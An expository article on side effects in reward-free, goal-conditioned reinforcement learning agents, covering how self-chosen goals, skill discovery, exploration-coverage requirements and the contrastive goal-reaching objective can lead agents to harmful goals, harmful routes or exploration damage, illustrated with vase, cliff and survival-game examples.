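# Side effects of goal-conditioned agents whose goals nobody has checked

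## Agents that learn by reaching goals, and what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually an engineer writes a reward function, which gives each step the agent takes a numerical score, and the agent learns to maximise its total. Some researchers leave out the reward function. Their agents pick states of the world as goals and practise reaching them, or search for any new behaviour, and finish training with many abilities that nobody requested. Often the goals are unchecked, meaning that no person, rule or model has judged them acceptable before the agent pursues them. Such an agent can learn to bring about a state that nobody wants, or do damage while reaching an acceptable one.

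### Learning without a reward

The standard formal model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, and a reward function $R$. ("Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) removes the reward function. The resulting reward-free process, $\{S, A, T, \rho_0\}$, describes what the agent can do and how the world responds, but not which states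 are good.

A goal can drive an agent's learning. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal $g$ as an input alongside the state, so one network can steer a robot to the kitchen or the hall depending on $g$. The goal space $G$ is the set of all goals the agent can receive or choose. These goals may be coordinates, camera images or sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". For each goal, the agent needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, which Colas and colleagues call a goal-achievement function.

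*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives this function its simplest form. Every goal $g$ has a test $f_g$ that returns 1 in states where the goal holds and 0 in all others, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step on which the test fails. The paper also assumes a map $m$ from each state $s$ to a goal that $s$ achieves, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. When goals are complete states, $m$ returns the state unchanged. In the robot-arm experiments, the state contained the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and speed of every object, while the goal was a target position for one object, within a fixed tolerance. So $m$ kept that object's position and dropped the rest, and the goal could be achieved whatever condition the rest ended up in.

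A signal of this kind is sparse. An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, so it receives minus one at every step and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues propose hindsight relabelling as a remedy. In their example, a hockey player shoots at the net and misses to the right, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm therefore stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with the outcome, $m(s_T)$, as the goal, where $s_T$ is the final state, and it trains on both. The agent thus learns to produce the outcomes it happens to reach, whether or not anyone wants them. Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. On a puzzle in which the agent had to match a target string by flipping one bit at a time, a standard algorithm managed strings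 of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it.

### Three families of agent

Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that set their own goals. At the start of an episode, such an agent observes the state and draws a goal from its goal space. It then acts, stores what happened, relabels the record by hindsight, computes its own reward and updates its policy. More advanced versions also revise the goal space and the rule for drawing goals from it. Most of these rules favour novel goals or goals of medium difficulty. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe the intended result as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, from easy goals to hard ones, until it has mastered every skill within reach. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025),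 in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, built a software wrapper that lets an agent train this way in ordinary test environments. They note that because the wrapper uses no knowledge of the particular environment, the agent values no goal above any other. They offer this as an explanation for unstable performance on individual goals, but it also means that the agent doesn't prefer a tidy room to a wrecked one.

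In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without a task reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill as a policy that takes a label $z$ as an extra input and alters the state of the environment in a consistent way. At the start of each episode, the method draws a label at random, and the agent uses it throughout. A second network, the discriminator, tries to infer the label from the states that the agent visits. The agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and $p$ is the probability of drawing that label. The reward is therefore higher in states that make the label easier to identify. The method also favours skills that act as randomly as possible, which pushes them into separate regions. A simulated two-legged runner, the "half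 cheetah", learnt to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Falling over is rewarded for the same reason as running, because the discriminator can easily recognise it.

Later methods in this family reward larger changes, because a discriminator can tell skills apart by very small differences and many early skills involved little movement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give more reward for changes that the agent's current skills cannot easily produce. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) describes another recent approach that widens exploration with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, object that the general approach ties skills to changes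 in the environment regardless of whether those changes are safe or desirable.

The remaining family explores by seeking novelty or surprise. All three families rely on intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that the agent computes itself, but in this family the signal comes from comparing what the agent encounters with what it already knew. The agent may be rewarded for reaching states it has seldom visited, for errors in its predictions or for gaining information. Engineers often add such a bonus when the task reward is too rare, or use it to gather data for a model of the environment. Colas and colleagues point out that these agents don't represent goals. A supervisor would therefore find no goals to vet, only a tendency to move towards whatever is unfamiliar.

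### Why researchers want such agents

Reward functions are hard to write. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. Having people judge an agent's behaviour also takes a lot of work, and Eysenbach and colleagues argue that unsupervised practice reduces how much human judgement a later task will need.

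The larger attraction is that an agent able to reach any reachable state could be used for tasks nobody had thought of when training began. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) starts from the idea that such an agent has complete mastery of its environment. The training time looks tolerable, at least in small worlds. Åström and colleagues found that their self-directed agents reached the best policy somewhat sooner than a conventional agent on one grid puzzle, but took two to three times as long to reach a similar level on another.

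*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) says that a single goal is easier to specify than a reward function, but that some tasks can't obviously be expressed as a goal. Åström and colleagues ran into a mild case of this problem. Their simulated car had to get past a point on a hill at any speed, but each goal in their system fixed both a position and a speed, so the method ignored many good ways of completing the task.

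### One robot and one vase

Most discussions of side effects go back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so the agent may badly disrupt the rest for a tiny advantage. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything in it that might be harmed. Researchers have since devised penalties for disturbance in general. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people prefer. They also note that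 a side effect everybody likes needs no prevention, so a side effect here means a change to the world that the goal did not call for and that people would object to.

In that example, a designer chose the task. Suppose instead that the robot chooses its own goals as it trains in somebody's flat, where the vase is on a low table.

The agent may choose the state in which the vase lies in pieces, and practise until it can produce that state reliably. This is a harmful goal, meaning a goal state that is itself an unwanted outcome. The breakage is not strictly a side effect, since it is part of the goal. The box-moving example has no harmful goal, because no designer would have asked for a broken vase. Skill discovery can lead to similar results without any explicit choice of goal. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents trained this way may learn to trip and roll,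 or to head for pitfalls and hazardous areas.

Suppose instead that the robot chooses, or is given, the goal of having the box by the window. Its arm may hit the vase because the quickest path runs through it, or the robot may set the box down safely and hit the vase a second later as the arm swings back. Both are harmful routes, in which the robot does damage on the way to an acceptable goal or just after reaching it. Hussonnois and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. They argue that an earlier method, which confined goals to regions that people preferred, is not enough because the behaviour between goals may be unacceptable even when the goals are fine.

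Exploration harm does not depend on the agent's goal. In its first days, the robot moves its arm more or less at random to learn what the arm does, and it breaks the vase regardless of what its owner later asks it to do. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, safe exploration, and give the example of a robot that tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They warn that following one coherent plan over a long period could do more damage than moving at random. This warning applies directly to agents that pursue goals of their own. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search, which continually looks for new behaviour, as an ambitiously aggressive form of exploration.

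One event can fall under two of these headings. A robot that practises breaking vases in a real flat has a harmful goal, and each practice run also counts as exploration harm.

### Checking goals only at the time of use

There is a serious case for leaving goals unchecked during training. On this view, training only gives the agent abilities, and a person decides later which of them to use. The ability to break a vase does no damage until somebody asks the agent to use it. Vetting every practice goal would take a lot of work, mostly on goals that no one will ever request, and a cautious filter might remove abilities that later prove useful. Records of breakages can also show which movements to avoid. The owner who gives the instruction knows the task and can see the room, so she can judge better than any supervisor of the training run.

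Several papers already propose training agents first and choosing their tasks later. Eysenbach and colleagues describe an unsupervised stage followed by a supervised one, and observe that for many tasks it is enough to pick the learned skill with the highest reward. Åström and colleagues speak of "generic training of agents prior to specific use cases". Colas and colleagues hope that people will one day set goals for trained agents directly and probe what they can do. All of them favor the arrangement for its flexibility or efficiency, so a defender has to add the safety argument. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) comes closer to supplying it. It notes that people turned wolves into dogs, and that breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, so an undirected process can yield creatures that respond well to later shaping. But it also cites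 cane toads and "killer bees" as interventions in living systems that went badly wrong.

The defence mostly works against harmful goals, because an owner who wants the box moved will not select a goal that includes a broken vase. It requires that somebody actually approves each goal and that the agent has stopped choosing goals for itself. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) challenges the second condition. It argues that a single inspection cannot establish the safety of a system that keeps producing new behaviour. If $R_t$ is the risk that an observer estimates at time $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk, one product of the system may satisfy $R_t \leq \epsilon$ while a later, more novel one exceeds the threshold, so the earlier approval gives little assurance. This is a position paper, and its formula shows how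 a certificate can fail but not how often. Still, the argument limits the defence to agents that finish learning and setting goals before they are put to use.

To catch harmful routes to a goal, a reviewer has to examine the agent's behaviour as well as the goal itself. Suppose the owner of a robot arm asks it for the box by the window. Any reviewer would approve that goal, but the arm could still smash a vase on the way, because the fault lies in its policy. Skill discovery makes review a little easier, since a skill is a whole behaviour that a person can watch before using it. But selecting skills by task reward, as Eysenbach and colleagues describe, would not help if the reward concerned only the box. A skill that smashes the vase would then rank as high as one that goes round it, or higher if smashing is quicker.

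Exploration harm happens before the moment of choice, so no choice can prevent it. The defence here relies on an assumption that Eysenbach and colleagues state openly, that interaction with the environment is "essentially free" in many practical settings. This holds in a simulator, where breaking a vase does no real damage. Amodei and colleagues recommend simulation for this reason, though they think some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when an agent moves from simulation to the real world and meets a difference it cannot handle. A policy that clears the simulated vase by a centimetre may not clear the real one, in which case the agent takes a harmful route in the real world even though its training did no harm.

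The assumption fails on hardware. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which presents a method for discovering skills on real robots, adds a safety constraint to the learning process because some skills, such as falling, can damage the robot. A small version of the problem appears in one of Åström and colleagues' grid worlds, which has a cliff. A conventional agent loses 100 points for each fall. The self-directed agents never saw that penalty and were worse at avoiding the edge early in training, although they eventually found the best path. In a grid world, a fall only sends the agent back to the start. Real environments impose a harder requirement, which Ecoffet and colleagues call "selective discovery". The agent must find desirable behaviours without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a simple test in which an agent must find as many new policies as possible without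 once running a policy that crashes into a wall.

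## How self-chosen goals come to include harmful states

An agent that sets its own goals needs a rule for picking the next one. Åström and colleagues compare three such rules, none of which has a term for harm. The goal space in their experiments is the full range of observations, so every cell in a grid world is a possible goal, including holes. In their continuous environment, a car on a hilly track, they divide the range of positions and speeds into 10,000 cells, choose a cell and use a random point inside it as the goal.

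### Three rules for picking a goal

The simplest rule, uniform sampling, gives every cell the same chance. The novelty rule favours cells where the agent has spent little time. Each cell gets the weight

$$w_N = \frac{1}{(p + 0.01)^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of all steps so far that the agent spent in that cell. The chance of picking a cell is proportional to its weight. The 0.01 prevents division by zero, and it means that a cell the agent has never visited gets a weight of 10,000, the highest possible.

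The intermediate-success rule favours goals that the agent reaches about as often as a target rate. If $q$ is the agent's success rate at a cell and $q^*$ is the target, the weight is

$$w_S = \frac{1}{(|q - q^*| + 0.01)^2}.$$

The target was 0.9 in the Cliff Walking grid and 0.75 in the other two environments. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) was the inspiration. It estimates each goal's success rate from the previous round of training, keeps the goals whose rate lies between a minimum and a maximum, and then trains a generator network to propose more goals of the same difficulty. The agent gets no reward to learn from if it never reaches a goal, and it has little left to learn from a goal it always reaches.

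Under both weighted rules, Åström and colleagues still pick one goal in ten uniformly at random, so that the agent does not get stuck on a small set of goals. Under the intermediate-success rule, the agent also sometimes tries a cell it has visited but never had as a goal.

### The cliff, worked through

Cliff Walking has 48 cells, 10 of which form a cliff. An agent that steps off the edge returns at once to the start, so it never observes itself in a cliff cell and its count of visits there stays at zero. The percentages and weights below are calculated from the settings that Åström and colleagues published, not measured in their experiments.

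Uniform sampling picks a cliff cell 10 times in 48, or 21% of the time.

For the novelty rule, suppose the agent has spread its steps evenly over the other 38 cells. Each of those has $p = 1/38$, about 0.026, and a weight of about 758. Each cliff cell has a weight of 10,000. The ten cliff cells therefore have a combined weight of 100,000 out of a total of about 128,800, or 78%. When the 10% of random picks are included, about 72% of the agent's goals are cliff cells.

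The cliff's share of the weight is largest when the agent visits the ordinary cells evenly. If it neglects some of them, their weights rise and the cliff's share falls. At the start, when the agent has seen only its starting cell, the other 47 cells are equally unfamiliar and the cliff gets about 21%. Its share then climbs as the agent becomes familiar with the ordinary cells. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, which Åström and colleagues say produces similar results, the cliff's share peaks at about 49%.

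The intermediate-success rule gives almost the opposite result. The agent's success rate at a cliff cell is zero, so with a target of 0.9 the weight is $1/0.91^2$, about 1.2. A cell exactly at the target has a weight of 10,000, and a cell that the agent reaches every time has a weight of about 83. Once the agent has mastered all 38 ordinary cells, the cliff has about 0.4% of the total weight, and most of the remaining cliff goals come from the random picks. But the rule rarely picks the cliff only because the agent never succeeds there, so a harmless cell behind a locked door would get the same weight.

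The agent still does not learn to stand on the cliff, however often it tries, because attempts to reach a cliff cell never succeed and so give it no successful example to learn from. Hindsight relabelling cannot supply one either. Åström and colleagues train on four relabelled goals for each original one, but all of the relabelled goals are cells that the agent did reach. An agent that aimed 72% of its attempts at the cliff might well fall more often, though, which would be exploration harm.

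### Harmful states within reach

Frozen Lake, another of the three environments, has pitfalls that end the episode instead of sending the agent back to the start. When the agent falls into one, its last observation is the pitfall, so hindsight relabelling can store the episode as a success at reaching it. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed the technique to let agents learn from undesired outcomes as well as desired ones.

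The robot in the flat knocks the vase off the table once, by accident. Relabelling turns the accident into a demonstration of how to break a vase. The robot has rarely seen a broken vase, so the novelty rule gives that state a high weight and the robot tries to reach it again. As the robot improves and its success rate approaches the target, the intermediate-success rule would give this goal the highest weight. Through ordinary practice, an agent may therefore learn to bring about harmful states that it can reach, although it learns nothing from an unreachable goal such as the cliff.

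Randomness in the environment can prolong that practice, and Colas and colleagues warn that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to it. On the frozen lake, the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side, so even the best policy cannot reach some cells reliably. Åström and colleagues report that their rule kept selecting these cells as goals after the agent had learned the best policy for reaching them. With the target at 0.75, a goal that even the best policy reaches only three times in four keeps its weight of 10,000 indefinitely, while the weight of a goal the agent always reaches drops to about 15. If the first goal were a hazard, the agent would keep practising it with nothing left to learn.

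One common change is to restrict goals to those the agent has already achieved. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) adopt this restriction in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* and call it an obvious modification for any practitioner. On the Cliff Walking grid, it would remove all ten cliff cells as goals. It is the wrong filter for safety, though, because it removes impossible goals but keeps every harmful goal the agent has already achieved.

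A list of goals generated by a general rule can include hazardous states. Matthews and colleagues defined 136 goals for Craftax-Classic, a small survival game. One family of goals was to have each type of block directly left, right, above or below the player, and another did the same for creatures. Lava is a type of block, so it was on the list. After a billion training steps, the agent could get beside lava on 85% of attempts, beside a skeleton on 94% and beside a zombie on 99%. It held exactly five pieces of coal on 41% of attempts and almost never made an iron pickaxe. The hazard goals only put the player next to a hazard, and only in a game, so the figures are better evidence of an indiscriminate list than of damage.

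The agent can learn a goal without choosing it. In the method that Matthews and colleagues propose, one network estimates how well each action serves every goal, and each step of experience updates all the estimates, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. With 512 goals, this slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about a single goal. They describe a hard goal that the agent has never reached when asked to, but has reached by accident while doing something else. The network forms a rough estimate from the accident, which may be enough for the agent to succeed when the goal is next set. A supervisor who wanted to prevent the agent from learning to break vases would therefore have to remove that goal from the learning step as well as from the goals the agent practices.

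*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that explores a simulated household through text. After each episode, a separate program called the "social peer" lists the outcomes that count as relevant, and only those become goals. This filter was added for efficiency, because the agent made few interesting discoveries when its memory filled up with trivial details. A filter in the same place could also exclude harmful outcomes, provided somebody could recognise them.

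### Why reward-free exploration requires coverage

Keeping an agent away from harmful states conflicts with the main attraction of reward-free learning, which is readiness for any later task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines this readiness precisely. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without any reward and records its states and actions. In the planning phase, it can no longer act and must use those same records to compute a near-optimal policy for every reward function it might be given, even one chosen to be as difficult as possible.

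A reward function may put all its value on a single state. If the agent never went there, its records cannot show which actions lead there, and its policy may be far from the best. The agent can safely neglect only those states that no behaviour is likely to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state $s$ at step $h$ "$\delta$-significant" if

$$\max_{\pi} P_h^{\pi}(s) \geq \delta,$$

which means that at least one policy $\pi$ reaches it at that step with probability $\delta$ or more. For an error of $\epsilon$ in the planning phase, they set $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Take 48 states, 100 steps, a maximum total reward of 100 and an $\epsilon$ of 1. The threshold is then about one in a million, so the agent may neglect only a state that the most determined policy would reach, at a given step, less than once in a million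 episodes. A vase on a low table is much easier to break than that.

The paper's coverage theorem says how much data the agent gathers about the remaining states. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a recorded episode contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $A$ be the number of actions. For every significant state and step,

$$\max_{a,\pi} \frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \leq 2SAH.$$

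If some policy would reach the state and take the action with probability $P$, the records contain that combination with probability at least $P/(2SAH)$.

The algorithm achieves this by making every state a target in turn. For each state and step, it creates an artificial reward, worth 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and trains policies to collect it. It then alters those policies so that the agent picks a random action on arrival. Finally, it gathers data by running a random mixture of all the policies. In a room with a vase, one batch of policies would learn to break the vase, and the agent would then try each of its movements among the pieces.

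Data on breakages can be useful, because a later reward function could award a point for every step on which the vase is whole, and an agent with no record of breakages could not plan for it. In the theory, the breakages also do no lasting damage, because every episode begins from the same distribution of starting states, but a real flat does not reset. The definition of significance lets the agent ignore rare states, but it makes no exception for bad ones.

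To prepare for every reward function, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs a number of episodes that grows with $S^2$, and they prove that no algorithm that does this can avoid that growth. With a single known reward, the number grows only with $S$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a narrower problem, with only $N$ reward functions in the planning phase, where an existing algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $S \log N$. A shorter list of later tasks therefore reduces the exploration needed, but the bound does not identify any state that the agent could leave alone.

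Safety limits conflict with coverage because they may rule out actions that the agent needs to try. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) reconcile the two by assuming that the agent starts with a safe policy. All these theorems concern idealised models, and a robot in a flat could not meet their conditions exactly. The novelty rule is still a rough attempt at the same coverage.

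### What a goal leaves unsaid

A goal may also specify only part of a state. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, for example, each goal fixed one object's position and left everything else free. If such a goal covers a box but not the vase beside it, the agent takes the quickest route for the box, whatever that does to the vase.

In Teodorescu and colleagues' text-based household, a goal counts as achieved when a certain phrase appears in the description of the room. If the phrase includes water but not how to get it, the agent may run the tap with the drain closed or empty a glass into the sink. If the phrase includes steam but not the stove, the agent can make steam some other way. The researchers treat this freedom as part of the environment's richness, which is reasonable in a simulated kitchen.

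A full-state goal fixes every variable, so it leaves none for the agent to set as it likes. If the goal is for the box to be by the window and the vase to be whole, a broken vase counts as failure. This protects the vase only if somebody chooses the right state. An agent that draws its goals from all the complete states it could observe will also draw states in which the vase is broken, and it will then try to break the vase as part of its goal.

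Full-state goals also fix variables that nobody cares about, such as the speed of the simulated car in Åström and colleagues' work. The goal for the harder hill was (−1.6, 0.0), so the car had to reach position −1.6 and stop there. The researchers plan to replace such points with ranges, so that the car could meet a goal at any speed. Ranges could also require the vase to be whole while leaving the robot's posture free. However, the researchers want the goal selector to tune difficulty by adjusting the ranges, and the usual way to make a goal easier is to widen its ranges, which leaves more variables free to change.

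Full-state goals may be impossible in complicated environments. Craftax generates a new world for each episode and shows the agent only part of it. Matthews and colleagues note that the agent therefore never sees the same observation twice, and a target observation would be meaningless. They argue that people usually want more abstract goals anyway, such as washing the dishes, which many different states satisfy. In this respect, a home is more like Craftax than a 48-cell grid, so a household robot's goals will mostly be partial.

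### Learned models and incomplete goals

If goals must leave something out, it matters who decides what to leave out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) examines this question for symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using a model made of explicit statements about the world, such as "the truck is at the factory". The paper defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition includes harmless changes, but the paper focuses on harmful ones.

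In the past, they argue, people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal tended to cover everything in the model that ought to change or stay the same. When a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may never have studied the model or the situation it describes.

Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which a goal can go wrong, and they argue that learned models make four of them more likely:

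- The person does not realise that a side effect is possible. She asks a robot to move and doesn't think of vases, whereas building the model by hand might have forced her to.
- She misunderstands the model's vocabulary, for instance how small an object has to be to count as "small".
- She does not know which statements the model contains, so she cannot use them to express what she wants.
- She expects the system to apply common sense, such as not injuring anyone. Learned models may bring planning to more untrained users, and instructions in ordinary language may strengthen the expectation.

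The remaining two are a vocabulary with no way to describe the damage and a model that wrongly rules it out. Klassen and colleagues do not claim that learning makes either more common.

They also reply to their own argument. A general-purpose learned model may describe far more of the world than one somebody wrote for a single task. A planner could then detect changes the person never mentioned and, in the simplest case, look for the plan that changes the fewest statements. Their example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but because the model records which cells have oil on them, a planner can find a better plan in which the truck cleans a few of those cells.

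The example is weak because researchers wrote the oil into the model by hand. A program that learned only what mattered for driving would have left it out, and the planner would have had nothing to detect. Klassen and colleagues accept this and call for models that capture more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. Their position paper includes no experiment on how often people omit something important, so it establishes a plausible mechanism but not how large the problem is. Their proposal for broader models is also untested on learned models.

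For an agent that picks its own goals, a forgetful owner becomes a problem only after training, when the owner starts giving instructions. The choice of variables in the goal space matters from the start of training. If a robot's goal space has no variable for the vase, the robot can never adopt the broken vase as a goal, but its owner can never ask for the vase to stay whole either. Adding the variable makes both goals possible, and the selection rules of Åström and colleagues would treat them alike.

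## What the goal-reaching objective leaves out

If an owner's goal for a robot does not mention a vase, the vase is not part of the quantity the robot learns to maximise. The robot can therefore learn to take a harmful route to an acceptable goal, such as one that breaks the vase.

### The discounted probability of being at the goal

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a goal $g$ as the probability of being there at the next step, scaled by a constant:

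$$r_g(s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This spares the designer from having to supply a measure of distance to the goal. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$:

$$Q_g^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}\, P^{\pi}(s_{t+h} = g \mid s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$ shrink with each step and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over future moments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next step has a weight of 0.01 and the average moment is 100 steps ahead. The value is the probability (in continuous spaces, the probability density) that the agent is at the goal at a moment drawn from this distribution. To maximise it, the policy has to "go to that goal and stay there", as Eysenbach and colleagues put it.

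The formula depends only on the discount factor and the probability of being at $g$ at each step. Two policies that have the same probability of being at $g$ at every step therefore have the same value, even if one of them wrecks the room on the way.

If the policies differ in speed, the objective favors the faster one. A policy that reaches the goal at step $k$ and stays there has a value of $\gamma^{k-1}$. Suppose the robot can move the box to the window in 10 steps if its arm hits the vase, or in 12 if it goes around. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.914 and 0.895, so the robot learns to hit the vase, however much the vase is worth.

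Under a full-state goal, a broken vase counts as failure, but the agent can still prefer a path that risks breaking it. Suppose the short path breaks the vase one time in a hundred. Its value is then 0.99 × 0.914, or 0.904, which is still higher than the safe path's. At this discount factor, the agent will accept about a 1% risk of breaking the vase for each step saved. If the agent repairs damage before reaching the goal, the damage lowers the path's value only by the effect of the time spent on the repair.

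The objective does discourage damage that gets in the way of the goal. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a four-legged robot must push a box aside to reach its target, and pushing it the wrong way makes the task unsolvable. An agent can learn from the objective to handle the box carefully, but only because the box blocks its path.

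### Learning the probability by comparison

An agent has to estimate these probabilities. In contrastive reinforcement learning, it does so by learning to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not. The method uses a critic to score actions and an actor to choose them.

The critic consists of two networks. One turns a state and an action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a goal into a vector $\psi(g)$ of the same length. Such vectors are called embeddings. In the basic version, the critic's score is their inner product,

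$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g),$$

which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.

To build a training example, the algorithm picks a state and action from the agent's own records, draws a number of steps from the distribution above, and looks up the state the agent reached that many steps later. This state is the positive example. The negative examples are future states of other recorded actions in the same batch.

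The critic then has to pick the positive example out of the batch. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th state and action, and $g_i$ for the state that followed it. The InfoNCE loss for this pair is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp f(x_i, g_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp f(x_i, g_j)}.$$

The fraction is the probability the critic assigns to the correct match. In a batch of 256, an untrained critic that scores all candidates alike assigns it 1/256, for a loss of about 5.5. When the critic assigns it one half, the loss is about 0.7. Eysenbach and colleagues mostly used a related loss built from yes-or-no questions. Bortkiewicz and colleagues used InfoNCE in both directions, matching goals to actions as well as actions to goals.

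A perfectly trained critic has the score

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of reaching $g$ after the action and $p(g)$ is how often $g$ turns up among future states in general. If $g$ makes up one future state in a thousand overall but one in fifty after a certain action, that action scores $\log 20$, or about 3. (InfoNCE on its own leaves an unknown constant for each state and action, so practical versions add a term to keep scores comparable.) Because $p(g)$ is the same for every action, the ranking of actions by score matches their ranking by probability.

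The algorithm trains the goal-conditioned policy, called the actor, to choose actions with high scores for the goal, then has the agent collect more records and repeats. Eysenbach and colleagues say that one can roughly read their paper as showing that hindsight relabelling is a complete algorithm by itself. Every state the agent reaches becomes a positive example for the actions that came before it, and the only label in the data is whether a state followed an action.

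The theory has an internal gap because the critic pools experience from the pursuit of many goals. It therefore estimates what an average of the agent's policies would reach, rather than what the policy for the current goal would reach. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that training improves the policy, up to a small error, if the algorithm discards records that would have been much more or less likely under the goal actually reached. This filter could hurt performance in practice, and they left it out of their main experiments.

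Later work has improved the networks and training methods but kept the same objective. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) increased the depth of the networks from the usual few layers to as many as 1,024, and report gains of 2 to 50 times on simulated movement and handling tasks. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains the critic on sequences of actions, but still seeks the policy most likely to reach the goal. A better estimate of the probability of reaching the goal makes the agent more capable, but the objective still doesn't account for the vase.

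### How failure drops out of the estimate

Harm that keeps an agent from being at its goal should reduce the value, even when the goal does not mention that harm. For example, a robot that falls over and cannot get up will not be at its goal afterwards. In many simulated tasks, a fall or collision ends the episode, and all the time after that should count as time away from the goal. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Arrive and Survive* that contrastive reinforcement learning leaves this time out of the calculation.

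Take one recorded action, and let $L$ be the number of valid states that follow it before a failure. The share of the discounted future that lies before the failure is

$$Z = \sum_{h=1}^{L} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1} = 1 - \gamma^{L}.$$

If the agent fails after $L$ steps, the moments before the failure carry a share $1-\gamma^L$ of the total weight, which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. The remaining share, $\gamma^L$, belongs to moments after the failure, when the agent cannot be at any goal. Let $\mu(g)$ be the total weight of the moments before the failure at which the agent was at $g$. The action's true value for goal $g$ is the average of $\mu(g)$ over all the futures that may follow the action.

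The standard algorithm does not use $\mu(g)$. It can draw positive examples only from states that exist, so it picks among the $L$ valid states and rescales their weights to add up to 1. It therefore draws $g$ with probability $\mu(g)/Z$. Since $Z$ is never more than 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu(g)}{Z}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}[\mu(g)] = Q_g^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The estimate is never too low, and the error is largest for the shortest futures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives these values:

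| Valid steps before failure, $L$ | Survival mass, $Z$ | Overweighting, $1/Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 1.01 |

Rescaling gives a future that ends in a fall after 10 steps the same weight as a long safe one, although it should have about a tenth as much.

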